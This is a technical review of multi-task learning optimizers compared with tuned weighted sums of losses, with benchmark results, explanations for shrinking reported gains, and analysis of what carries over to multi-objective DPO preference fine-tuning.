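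On Multi-MNIST, with ten runs per method, accuracy averaged 94.76% for equal weights, 94.78% for MGDA and 94.79% for PCGrad, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.2 to ±0.4 points. On CelebA, with three runs per method, random loss weighting had the highest average, 90.99%, but its lead over PCGrad (90.93%) and equal weights (90.90%) was too small to be meaningful. MGDA averaged 90.22%, and its confidence interval was entirely below that of equal weights.

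The results on two-task Cityscapes are less conclusive. PCGrad's relative depth error was 8% lower than that of equal weights (43.8 against 47.6), but each figure had an interval of about ±5 points. The experiment could not distinguish the methods on this measure, but it also did not show that they perform equally well.

For Meta-World, Kurin and colleagues used a larger replay buffer, added a penalty on the policy network's parameters and changed how the training code rescales rewards. They made the same options available to every method. Over ten runs on MT10, no method significantly outperformed equal weights, contrary to earlier papers' results for PCGrad. On MT50, PCGrad's average was slightly higher than that of equal weights, but the difference was not significant, and they reused the MT10 settings instead of tuning again. Every IMTL run crashed.

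How much a result depends on the experimental set-up is plain from CelebA errors that Xin and colleagues collected from the literature and added to their own:

| Where the result appeared | Weighted sum (%) | MGDA (%) | PCGrad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 | – |
| Paper introducing GradDrop | 8.71 | 10.82 | 8.72 |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95 | 8.69 |
| Paper introducing IMTL | 9.99 | 9.96 | 10.01 |
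| Kurin and colleagues | 9.10 | 9.78 | 9.07 |
| Xin and colleagues (test data) | 9.23 | 9.53 | 9.35 |

The weighted sum's result alone ranges from 8.71% to 9.99%, a spread almost as large as the 1.37 points that MGDA gained over it in Sener and Koltun's comparison. MGDA clearly beat the weighted sum there, lost to it by 2.11 points in the GradDrop paper and roughly tied with it in the IMTL paper. PCGrad and the weighted sum never differ by more than 0.12 points in a study that ran both.

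### Does any optimizer lie beyond the weighted-sum front?

Kurin and colleagues tested only equal weights, so their results don't show what a search over weights would add. They cite an earlier survey of pixel-level vision tasks in which tuned weighted sums were competitive with MGDA. Xin and colleagues went further and mapped the whole Pareto front.

Xin and colleagues trained translation models on two language pairs at a time, combining English to French with English to Chinese, German or Romanian. They set the task weights by varying each pair's share of the training batch, which on average has the same effect as weighting the losses. For each Pareto front, they trained 54 models, using nine shares for French, from 10% to 90%, and six learning rates. They used the same learning rates, batch size and number of steps for MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL, random loss weighting and GradNorm, which adjusts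 the loss weights during training. They kept the base model small, at 120 million parameters, so that the two tasks would compete for capacity, which is when the specialised optimizers should help most.

With Chinese or German as the second language, every optimizer produced models on the same trade-off front as the weighted sums. The results differed for Romanian because it had about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. There, the trade-off disappeared on held-out data, and weights of roughly 30% and 70% gave the best result on both tasks. Only the weighted sum found these models, while the other methods stayed near equal weights and did considerably worse.

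A single average score would have hidden much of this. MGDA beats PCGrad and GradNorm if French counts for 90% of the score, but loses to both if the two languages count equally. Under every weighting, some fixed share did better than all three. A paper that reports one average can thus make an optimizer look superior because it happens to stop near a trade-off between tasks that scores well on that average.

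On Cityscapes, where Xin and colleagues trained 1,960 models, the specialised optimizers fell clearly short of the front. The segmentation loss is about ten times as large as the depth loss, and most of the best models gave segmentation a weight below 0.2. This conflicts with Kurin and colleagues' finding that equal weights suffice on the same two tasks. One possible reason is that Kurin and colleagues could pick a different checkpoint for each measure, so a model did not have to do well on both tasks at the same checkpoint. On CelebA (1,008 models) and Multi-MNIST (720 models), no specialised optimizer beat the weighted sum. The Multi-MNIST result conflicts with Sener and Koltun's report that no fixed weighting came close to MGDA's performance.

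The translation study tried 54 settings of the weighted sum for each pair of tasks, but only six for PCGrad, which has no method-specific settings. This imbalance is reasonable for testing whether an optimizer can reach beyond the front, since one model beyond it would be enough to show that it can. The comparison is weaker evidence of which method would do best for a developer limited to six runs.

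*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) tested CAGrad, which neither 2022 study had tested, and replaced the grid of weights with an automated search. The search used population-based training, in which 12 models with different loss weights train in parallel. Every few epochs (passes through the data), the worst models are replaced by copies of the best with slightly altered loss weights. The researchers then trained new models with the loss weights the search found. They tried three learning rates for every method and averaged the results over two random seeds.

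Royer and colleagues tested this on DomainNet, a dataset in which one network classifies pictures in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. On a small network, average accuracy was 48.0% with the searched weights, 46.8% with equal weights and 42.8% with either CAGrad or PCGrad. The searched weights, equal weights and CAGrad ranked in the same order on a network four times as wide. On the small network, equal weights beat CAGrad in all six styles. The searched weights had a higher average than equal weights but lower accuracy on infographics and sketches. They caution that DomainNet may be an unfair test of the specialised optimizers, which were not designed for one task with several kinds of input.

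On CelebA, with the 40 labels grouped into eight tasks, the methods performed almost equally. The best weight search reached 91.28%, CAGrad 91.27%, equal weights 91.23% and PCGrad 91.18%. Royer and colleagues doubt that CelebA is a robust enough benchmark to distinguish the methods. The same doubt applies to earlier papers that claimed gains on CelebA.

### Where equal weights fall short

Gama and Grassi (2025) gave the most substantial reply to the 2022 studies in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*. They accepted that earlier papers had tuned their baselines poorly, but argued that the problems in the 2022 studies were too easy to need a specialised optimizer. They therefore tuned 16 methods, including equal weights, on a different version of Multi-MNIST, in which the network classifies one digit and redraws the other. The two tasks use different losses and produce gradients of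 different sizes. For each method, they ran 42 combinations of learning rate and dropout five times each, then ran the best combination five more times.

Most of the specialised methods now beat equal weights, but PCGrad barely did. Average performance relative to single-task networks was −9.0% for equal weights, −8.2% for PCGrad, −6.4% for MGDA (with Sener and Koltun's shortcut) and −2.1% for CAGrad. Gama and Grassi then tested eight promising methods on harder problems, dropping PCGrad and MGDA, the two oldest. Their later results therefore support CAGrad and several newer optimizers but provide no evidence for PCGrad or MGDA.

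They then made Cityscapes harder step by step, comparing equal weights with IMTL. They found no advantage for IMTL in the two-task set-up of Kurin and colleagues, even with a smaller network. IMTL did better when they added a third task, outlining individual objects, and its advantage grew substantially when they raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19. Their last test used QM9, a chemistry dataset, to train the network to predict 11 properties of small molecules. IMTL was too unstable to finish most of its runs.

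Gama and Grassi also tested fixed weights. They chose them without a grid search, by recording the effective weights that a specialised optimizer used during training, smoothing them over time and taking the final values. They then trained with an ordinary weighted sum using those values. The next table shows performance relative to single-task networks, so higher is better. FAMO adjusts its weights based on the loss values, without computing a gradient for every task.

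| Problem | Equal weights | CAGrad | FAMO | Best specialised method | Fixed weights copied from an optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classification and redrawing | −9.0% | −2.1% | −2.7% | −2.1% | −3.3% |
| Cityscapes, three tasks, 19 classes | −5.3% | −3.1% | −0.1% | +0.6% | +0.1% |
| QM9, 11 tasks | −135.7% | −70.1% | −56.9% | −53.6% | −53.7% |

The copied weights recovered 84% of the gap between equal weights and the best method on the digits, 93% on Cityscapes and nearly all of it on QM9. This is strong evidence against treating equal weights as a tuned baseline. It also suggests that most of the improvement over equal weights came from the balance between tasks, which fixed weights can provide, and less from choosing a new combination at every step. The remaining 1.1-point gap on the digits could be a real advantage of adapting the weights, or it could exist because nobody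 searched for better fixed weights after copying the first set.

The fixed weights were less stable. On QM9, weights copied from the best-performing optimizer run gave results from about −50% to −95%, depending on the run. Gama and Grassi got the figure in the table using weights from a run at a lower learning rate. A developer who copied weights only once could have got a much worse model.

They measured the cosine between each task's gradient and the average gradient to explain which problems benefit from a specialised optimizer. The cosine was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights did well, 0.45 on the harder Cityscapes versions and 0.3 on QM9. They treat a lower value as a sign of more interference, but part of the fall comes from having more tasks. If $K$ gradients have equal lengths and are perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt K$ with their average, which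 is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. The QM9 value is therefore what we would expect from eleven tasks with no conflict, and the Cityscapes value could come from gradients of unequal length as well as from conflict.

One of their negative results may matter more for preference fine-tuning. When both Multi-MNIST tasks were of the same kind (two classifications or two redrawings), the effective weights of nearly every optimizer stayed close to 0.5 and performance matched that of equal weights. This held even for the two redrawing tasks, which interfered so much that the shared network did about 20% worse than separate ones. Two DPO losses also share a formula, a network and a starting value, so helpfulness and harmlessness may be closer to this case than to QM9, though one dataset can still produce much larger gradients than the other.

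### The price of good weights

Even critics of the specialised optimizers concede that finding good weights takes a lot of compute. Xin and colleagues call their grid search computationally prohibitive, and Gama and Grassi conclude that fixed weights work but are no longer worth the effort now that there are adaptive methods that need little compute, such as FAMO. Since FAMO doesn't need a separate gradient for each task, this argument supports adaptive weighting but gives little support to gradient conflict resolution. In the table above, FAMO outperforms CAGrad on two of the three problems.

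The compute needed to tune the weights depends mostly on the number of tasks. Two objectives require choosing only one weight, and nine values cover it at intervals of 0.1. Four objectives would require 84 combinations at the same intervals, if all weights must be positive. The automated search of Royer and colleagues keeps the number of models fixed, at 12 in most of their experiments. It raised accuracy on DomainNet by 1.2 points with the small network and by 0.4 with the wider one. On CelebA, a variant that used eight models gained 0.05 points over equal weights, and CAGrad nearly matched that result without any weight search.

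A search can also take less compute if it is run on a smaller model. In experiments with two tasks or two kinds of input, Royer and colleagues found that the ranking of different loss weights changed little with network size, and they suggest using the best loss weights for one network as the starting point for another from the same family. It is uncertain whether this carries over to language models. Mahadik and colleagues found that settings transferred poorly between model sizes in DPO, but those settings did not include loss weights, since a single objective has none.

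Some rules avoid most of the search for good weights. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) sets each task's weight in inverse proportion to the length of its gradient and ignores the angles between gradients. On two image datasets, its results and average weights were close to those of a grid search. A good weighting can be far from equal, since on one of these datasets, NYUv2 with four tasks, the grid search chose weights of 1, 1, 2 and 50. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) shortens the search over the other settings by tuning the learning rate and any method-specific settings first, then the weight decay. In one test this led to the same settings as a full grid search, and in another to a slightly worse score.

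A fair comparison also has to consider other uses for the extra compute. In the translation experiments, MGDA slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. Xin and colleagues found that a weighted sum could train a model four times as deep at 5.5 steps per second. The deeper model's front was better than the small model's on both languages, while the specialised optimizers had stayed on the small model's front. A developer who fine-tunes an existing language model and cannot add layers could instead use the compute for more runs with other weights in the sum.

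### Where the matter stands in 2026

Results on QM9 and the harder version of Cityscapes contradict the claim that equal weights are always enough, and the Cityscapes results of Xin and colleagues had already cast doubt on it in 2022. Kurin and colleagues had said they did not rule out settings where equal weights would underperform. The stronger finding of Xin and colleagues, that a well-chosen weighted sum does as well as the specialised optimizers, has held up better. The main reply to it ultimately confirmed that fixed weights are competitive.

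Some reports point the other way. *Quantifying Task Priority for Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) proposes an optimizer that beat earlier ones on most tasks and under almost every loss scaling the paper tried. The optimizer also reached the lowest final training loss on every task of two image datasets, so better regularization alone would not explain its results. The baselines used hand-tuned loss weights from earlier work, which is a better standard than equal weights but not a sweep. The new method also gave each task its own normalization layers, adding about 0.05% to the parameters, so the optimizer may not account for all of the improvement.

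Other researchers have examined whether conflict harms multitask models. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) studied six groups of tasks, including a standard set of language-understanding tests, with three random seeds each. More conflict was associated with worse optimization, but had little or no correlation with how well a task generalised to new data. Royer and colleagues had similarly found that on CelebA, conflicts became more frequent towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. Removing conflict may therefore improve the quantity these optimizers target without improving the finished model.

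The field still lacks the common benchmark that Xin and colleagues asked for in 2022, with fixed validation and test data on which each new paper would have to beat the best previous baseline. Gama and Grassi made the same complaint in 2025. *DeepMTL2R* (2026) is a partial step toward one. It is a software library that implements 21 weighting and gradient-based methods in one framework for ranking search results. Some new work has gone back to combining the losses. *SIMS* (2026) does so to avoid the memory and compute that per-task gradients require.

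None of the comparisons in the following table involved fine-tuning a language model on preferences. The closest experiments are Xin and colleagues' on translation models, which had fewer than 200 million parameters and were trained from scratch.

| Study | Tasks | Tuned for the weighted sum | Tuned for the specialised optimizers | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurin and colleagues | Multi-MNIST, CelebA, two-task Cityscapes, MT10, MT50 | Learning rate and regularization, with equal weights | Learning rate and regularization | 10 per method on Multi-MNIST and MT10, 3 on CelebA | No optimizer consistently better than equal weights |
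| Xin and colleagues, translation | English to French with Chinese, German or Romanian | 9 sampling shares and 6 learning rates | 6 learning rates, plus GradNorm's own setting | 589 models in total | Optimizers on the weighted-sum front, and worse on held-out data with Romanian |
| Xin and colleagues, vision | Multi-MNIST, CelebA, two-task Cityscapes | Learning rate and regularization, plus a weight sweep on Cityscapes | Learning rate and regularization | 3,688 models in total | Optimizers short of the front on Cityscapes, no better elsewhere |
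| Royer and colleagues | DomainNet (6 picture styles), CelebA (8 tasks) | Weights by automated search, 3 learning rates | 3 learning rates | 2 seeds per final model | Searched weights ahead on DomainNet, near tie on CelebA |
| Gama and Grassi | Digit classification and redrawing, three-task Cityscapes, QM9 | Learning rate, and regularization except on QM9; equal weights or weights copied from an optimizer | The same, plus each method's own settings | 10 per method on digits, at least 3 elsewhere | Several optimizers well ahead of equal weights, copied weights close to the best |

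## Why did the reported gains shrink when the baseline was tuned?

Xin et al. and Kurin et al. each corrected several faults of earlier comparisons at once, so their results don't show which correction made the gains shrink. The cause matters because some of the possible causes depend on conditions that may not hold in preference fine-tuning.

The reported gains have four main possible explanations, and more than one can be true. The specialised optimizers may have found better weights, taken steps of a more suitable length or reduced overfitting, or the papers' procedures may have favoured the new method.

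### Better weights

If the effective weights of a gradient conflict resolution method stay roughly constant, the method amounts to a search for good weights, and a weighted sum with the same fixed weights should perform equally well.

Xin and colleagues plotted the weights that PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and IMTL used while training translation models, and found that they barely changed in most runs. Gama and Grassi found that the weights on their three problems gradually settled, which helps explain why fixed weights copied from the end of a run performed well. *AutoScale* (2025) builds on this overlap between specialised optimizers and fixed weights by using measures from the optimizers, such as how similar the gradients are in length, to guide the choice of fixed weights.

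The same thing can happen within a single task. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* splits an image classification loss into one loss per class, using datasets in which some classes have few examples. Ordinary training weights each class by its share of the examples, so rare classes have little influence. Balancing the classes in a plain weighted sum produced most of the improvement. If MGDA had been compared only with ordinary training, all of the improvement would have been attributed to MGDA. But on a model that compresses and reconstructs face images, the reconstruction score was 79.0 with fixed weights and 46.6 with normalised MGDA (lower is better). A search over the weights would be needed to tell how much of that gain a better fixed weighting could achieve.

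With two objectives, we can work out when the methods depart from equal weights. Suppose two conflicting gradients have the same length and meet at an angle $\phi$, and let $g_0$ be their average. The formulas for the three methods then reduce to

$$d_{\mathrm{MGDA}}=g_0,\qquad d_{\mathrm{PCGrad}}=2\,(1+|\cos\phi|)\,g_0,\qquad d_{\mathrm{CAGrad}}=(1+c)\,g_0.$$

When two objectives have gradients of equal length, all three updates point in the same direction as the equally weighted sum, no matter how strongly the gradients conflict.

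In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) also found that tasks differed in gradient length. On three image datasets, they compared the gradients of two tasks on one image with the gradients of one task on two images. They found no consistent evidence that the angles were worse between tasks than between images, but the lengths differed more between tasks throughout training. That difference stayed fairly steady, which they take as support for fixed weights.

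If better weights explain the gains, tuning the weights alone should make the baseline perform as well as the specialised optimizer. The translation results and most of the results with copied weights fit this prediction. Better weights do not fully explain the 1.1-point gap that remained in the digit experiment.

### A more suitable step length

A shared learning rate can suit one method's update length better than another's, and the Adam optimizer removes only part of this problem. For each parameter, it keeps a running average $m_t$ of recent updates and a running average $v_t$ of their squares, and then takes the step

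$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a method makes every update $k$ times as long, both $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ grow by a factor of $k$, which cancels. CAGrad's factor of $1+c$ in the equal-length case is constant, so under Adam, CAGrad would train almost exactly like equal weights.

A factor that varies from step to step does not cancel, because Adam's two averages adapt at different speeds. At Adam's usual settings, $m_t$ mainly reflects the last ten or so training steps and $v_t$ the last thousand. Suppose one parameter's update has long been 1, then rises to 2 and stays there. Adam's step grows to 1.88 times its old size within 35 training steps. It then shrinks as $v_t$ catches up, but is still 1.18 times its old size after 1,000 training steps. PCGrad's factor can vary, since it is 2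 without conflict and approaches 4 as the gradients become opposed. MGDA's update shortens as training nears a Pareto-critical point, and Adam gradually undoes some of that shortening.

Elich and colleagues prove that Adam cancels a constant loss weight in an output head that serves only one task, but not in the parameters that tasks share. Language models normally have no separate head for each task, so the relative weights of their objectives still affect training.

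Elich and colleagues also reran the two-parameter problem that Liu and colleagues used to introduce CAGrad. For each method, the table shows how many steps Adam took to reach the lowest average loss from the slowest of three starting points.

| Learning rate | Equal weights | CAGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (original experiment) | Not always within 100,000 | 57,700 |
| 0.01 | 9,015 | 11,239 |
| 0.1 | 709 | 802 |

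With Adam, CAGrad had an advantage over equal weights only at the learning rate used in the original experiment. With plain gradient descent, however, CAGrad succeeded at four of the five learning rates tested, while equal weights failed at all five. Language-model developers seldom use plain gradient descent.

The choice of optimizer also affected results on real data. Elich and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each method on Cityscapes. With one network, CAGrad had the best average score under gradient descent with momentum, but a method that only reweights the losses came first under Adam. On CelebA, Xin and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the learning rate.

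The baseline's batch size also needs tuning. In *The Importance of Temperature in Multi-Task Optimization*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2022) study the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which controls how noisy the steps are. In some settings, ordinary gradient descent with a carefully chosen ratio matched or beat PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm. The best ratio differed between tasks, so even a tuned ratio is a compromise between them.

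If step length explains a gain, the gap should close when each method gets its own learning rate, even if the loss weights stay equal. The gap did close in the two-parameter problem. But step length cannot explain the results of Gama and Grassi, who tuned the learning rate for every method and still found that equal weights performed much worse on their harder problems.

### Accidental regularization

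Kurin and colleagues propose that specialised optimizers help by acting as regularizers. They describe two ways this could happen.

One reason is early stopping. Training on the equally weighted sum stops only where the gradients sum to zero. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-critical point, which includes all of those points and usually many more, and PCGrad can stop where two gradients are exactly opposed. Both methods are therefore more likely to stop before fully fitting the training data.

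The other is noise, such as PCGrad's partly random rescaling of the losses when there are more than two tasks. Noise tends to move training from narrow minima of the loss to flatter ones, which often generalise better.

Random loss weighting ignores the gradients, so it can be used to test the effect of noise separately. In *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021) draw weights that are equal on average, which amounts to equal weighting plus noise. If random weighting matches PCGrad, resolving conflict has probably contributed little. Lin and colleagues report that random weights beat equal weights and were competitive with twelve specialised methods on image and multilingual problems. But they ran the rival methods with settings from the original papers, so their comparison has the same weakness as many of the comparisons they question.

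Kurin and colleagues tested their explanation by removing dropout and weight decay from the CelebA experiment. The specialised optimizers overfitted later than the equally weighted sum and behaved much like a weighted sum with weight decay. With early stopping, the equally weighted sum matched them. MGDA and IMTL also ended with a higher training loss, at points where the summed gradient was still large, which fits the idea that they stop before minimising the summed loss. A random mask that ignored the signs of the gradients gave nearly the same results as GradDrop.

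The settings chosen in their main CelebA experiment only partly fit the regularization explanation. MGDA did best with a tenth of the weight decay that the equally weighted sum needed, as expected if MGDA itself regularizes. But PCGrad needed as much weight decay as the equally weighted sum.

Other evidence counts against regularization as a general explanation. In Xin and colleagues' English–Romanian experiment, performance on new data depended mainly on regularizing the task with little data, yet the specialised optimizers performed worse. On Gama and Grassi's digit problem, two versions of random loss weighting scored 0.9 and 1.4 points below equal weights, so noise in the weights does not explain CAGrad's large gain there.

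In a later study of training trajectories, Mueller and colleagues confirmed that specialised optimizers stop before fully minimising the training loss on several tasks, but this correlated little with which tasks improved. With PCGrad on one image dataset, four tasks had noticeably different results. All four ended with a higher training loss and in a flatter region of the loss surface, whether their results had improved or got worse.

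*Towards Calibrated Gradient based Multi Task Learning* (2026) reports that larger batches, which make gradients less noisy, improved MGDA, CAGrad and a third method on NYUv2 despite fewer training steps. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these methods work on that benchmark, although larger batches might also help equal weights.

If the specialised optimizer's gains come from regularization, a well-regularized baseline should match it on new data, and the optimizer should have no advantage in training loss. The CelebA results fit this explanation. But Gama and Grassi regularized every method on the digits and Cityscapes, and a gap remained.

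### Procedures that favour the new method

The last explanation needs no difference between the algorithms. Xin and colleagues measured how much the choice of data for the final score matters on CelebA:

| Method | Validation error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8.73 | 9.23 |
| PCGrad | 8.89 | 9.35 |
| MGDA | 9.24 | 9.53 |

Validation errors are lower than test errors partly because researchers keep the best of many noisy validation scores. According to Xin and colleagues, many published CelebA figures resemble validation errors. Comparing one method's validation error with another's test error could create an apparent gain of up to half a point, nearly twice PCGrad's published advantage over MGDA.

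Reporting validation scores inflates the results of every method, so it favours the new method mainly when that method gets more runs. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The best of nine runs of one method will then beat a single run of the other by about 0.15 points on average. Real searches vary the settings as well as the random seed, so the advantage can be much larger.

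Copying baseline results from an earlier paper introduces differences in code, data preparation and training time into the comparison. Even for the same method, the weighted sum, published CelebA errors vary widely between papers.

Unequal hyperparameter search still occurs. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares its new optimizer with seven others at their default settings. One of the seven collapsed to an average clinical score of 0.076. The paper attributes this to the method's design, but unsuitable default settings could also have caused it.

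If a gain comes from the experimental procedure rather than the algorithm, it should shrink or change sign when both methods get equal hyperparameter search, repeated runs and fresh test data. The conflicting CelebA results across papers seem to fit this pattern. It is much harder to attribute results to procedure when the experiments already used equal search and separate test data, as Gama and Grassi's did.

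### What carries over to preference fine-tuning

Procedural bias applies fully to preference fine-tuning, since none of it depends on the type of loss. Preference fine-tuning also adds another way for it to arise. DPO's validation loss is a poor guide to response quality, as Mahadik and colleagues found, so developers often choose a checkpoint by having a reward model or another language model score its responses. If the reported result comes from the same scorer on the same prompts, it is biased in the same way as a validation score used to choose the checkpoint.

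The learning-rate problem also applies to preference fine-tuning, but less strongly. Adam removes constant differences in update length, but in the example above, a sudden change in length still affected its updates after 1,000 steps. Preference runs are not much longer than that. One pass over the 92,858 summary pairs that Chen and colleagues used would take about 1,450 steps at a batch size of 64. DPO is also sensitive to the learning rate, which is another reason to tune the rate separately for each method.

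Whether better weights could explain a gain depends on the gradient lengths. In multitask learning these often differ because the losses have different units or formulas, as on Cityscapes. DPO losses share a formula, and the gradient from one preference pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $z$ is the difference between the model's implied rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. At the start $z=0$ for every pair. If two objectives label the same pair in opposite ways, the bracket only changes sign, so the two gradients have equal lengths.

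The average gradients of the two objectives can still differ in length. Gradients from different pairs partly cancel when they point in different directions, so an objective with noisy labels may have a shorter average gradient than one with consistent labels. As training proceeds, $\sigma(-z)$ shrinks for pairs that the model orders correctly, so the gradient of an objective that the model learns quickly tends to shrink too. Gama and Grassi list similar label distributions and similar learning speeds among the conditions that explain why optimizers stay near equal weights on two tasks of the same kind. We can only find out whether helpfulness and harmlessness meet these conditions by taking measurements during training.

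With more than two objectives, equal gradient lengths no longer guarantee that the methods are equivalent to equal weighting. For example, if three gradients have equal length, two are identical and the third is perpendicular to both, MGDA gives the third a weight of one half, while equal weighting gives it one third.

The regularization explanation needs the most new testing. Its best evidence comes from CelebA, where networks saw the same images many times and overfitted. A model trained for a single pass sees each pair only once, so delaying overfitting should help less. A short run may also end before any method converges, which weakens the argument about stopping points.

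DPO's pull towards the reference model could produce a similar effect. A conflict resolution method that takes shorter or more cautious steps ends closer to the reference, so it may keep more of the abilities that the preference data do not cover. A weighted sum could do the same with a larger $\beta$, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop. If the conflict resolution method scores better only because it stays closer to the reference, tuning those settings for the weighted sum should remove the gain.

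It is unclear what difference starting from a pretrained model makes. A large pretrained model already has many features that several objectives can use, which should reduce the competition for capacity that Xin and colleagues deliberately created by using small networks. A specialised optimizer would then have less to fix. But extra capacity cannot resolve contradictory labels, such as those on the serial-killer pair. The multitask benchmarks contain no such conflict, because each task has its own correct answer. One network can, in principle, both label the objects in a street scene and estimate their distance perfectly.

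## Can a weighted sum reach every trade-off between preferences?

Contradictory labels force a trade-off that no optimizer can remove, so developers need a way to choose where on it their model ends up. Weighted sums of DPO losses can reach every point on the Pareto front if the model is flexible enough to treat every response separately. Real networks are less flexible, so there may be exceptions. A common objection to weighted sums is that no choice of weights reaches some points, which is true for some shapes of the front. If it is true in preference fine-tuning, gradient conflict resolution methods could produce models that no weighted sum can.

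### How a weighted sum can miss a compromise

Suppose only three models are attainable, with helpfulness and harmlessness losses of (0.2, 1.0), (1.0, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.65). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. With equal weights that sum to 1, the weighted loss is 0.6 for each extreme model and 0.65 for the compromise. Any other weights with the same sum reduce one extreme model's loss below 0.6 and leave the compromise's at 0.65, so no choice of weights selects the compromise.

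On a plot of the two losses, all outcomes with the same weighted loss lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Minimising the weighted loss moves this line towards lower losses for as long as it touches an attainable outcome. The last point it touches is never inside a dent in the front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states the usual objection, that varying the weights finds only the convex part of the front. (A front is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it.) Vári-Kakas and colleagues apply this objection to DPO and give it as one reason for changing the weights during training.

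The objection holds only if the Pareto front is not convex. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, but this does not establish that the front is non-convex. Convex losses guarantee a convex front, but non-convex losses can have one too.

Chen and colleagues argue instead that when gradients oppose each other, there may be no update that improves every objective, so a weighted loss must favour some objectives at the expense of others, even with careful tuning. But if no such update exists, conflict resolution cannot find one either. If one does exist for two objectives, some weighted sum of their gradients also improves both, as the range of suitable weights calculated earlier shows.

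### Networks too small for their tasks

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when weighted sums miss part of the front for a simple linear network. The network compresses its input into $q$ shared features and uses them to predict a separate number for each of $k$ tasks.

If the network has at least as many features as tasks, it can fit every task as well as a separate linear model could. The Pareto front then shrinks to a single point, which any positive weights reach. Hu and colleagues note that the same holds for wide enough non-linear networks.

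When a model has fewer features than tasks, the tasks compete. With only one feature, the attainable outcomes for $k$ tasks form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, and a balanced compromise can lie where several of these surfaces meet. Optimizing a weighted sum never reaches that point, because moving along at least one of the surfaces improves the sum.

Whether a weighted sum can reach the whole front depends on the correlations between the best linear predictions for each task. With one feature, it can if reversing the signs of some tasks' predictions leaves no two tasks negatively correlated. Reversing a sign makes no difference to the network, which can reverse the matching output weight. If no choice of signs meets this condition, the weighted sum misses part of the front, under mild technical assumptions. A similar condition applies when there is one fewer feature than tasks.

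The condition fails, for example, when three tasks are all negatively correlated with one another. Reversing one task makes two of the correlations positive but leaves the third negative. For tasks with random predictions, the chance of meeting the condition falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks. With two tasks, the condition always holds, because reversing one of them turns a negative correlation positive. In this kind of network, a weighted sum therefore reaches every trade-off between two objectives and can miss some only when there are three or more.

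Hu and colleagues tested their theory on three tasks from SARCOS, a robotics dataset, using a network with one shared feature. They trained 100,000 networks with random loss weights. The results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. From several random starting points, MGDA, with and without Sener and Koltun's shortcut, converged to balanced points in the middle that no weighted sum had reached. This is good evidence that a conflict resolution method can produce outcomes that a weighted sum cannot. But the user cannot choose which balanced point MGDA reaches, and Hu and colleagues say they do not endorse it or any other specific algorithm.

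They also propose repairing the weighted sum by training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. The expected losses are then a weighted average of the two networks' losses, which fills in any dent. A developer could do the same with two language models, but would have to store both, and their combined behaviour would be less predictable.

Preference fine-tuning differs from both cases because a language model has far more capacity than a network with one feature, and contradictory labels keep its Pareto front from shrinking to a point.

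### If the model could give any response any probability

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the actions are whole responses to a prompt. Preference fine-tuning usually aims at a high reward while keeping the policy close to the reference model, which for objective $i$ means maximising

$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

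averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the reference model.

Suppose the model could represent any policy. Averaging the probabilities of two policies gives a third, whose expected reward is the average of theirs. Its KL penalty is no larger than the average of their penalties, because the KL divergence is convex. The averaged policy therefore scores at least as well as the average of the two on every objective, so the Pareto front does not curve inward, and each Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

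The best policy for given weights has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with the weighted sum of the rewards in place of a single reward. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the formula for a single improvement step:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

A small change in the weights changes these probabilities only slightly, so a fine sweep over the weights traces the front without skipping parts of it.

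DPO instead minimises a loss on preference pairs, so the argument needs one more step, which is not in any of the cited papers. If each response to each prompt has its own free score $s(x,y)$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{s(x,y)}$, then the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses to the same prompt equals the difference between their scores. The DPO loss on a pair is a convex function of that difference, so every objective's DPO loss is convex in the scores. This meets the condition that Xin and colleagues state for weighted sums to reach every point on the front.

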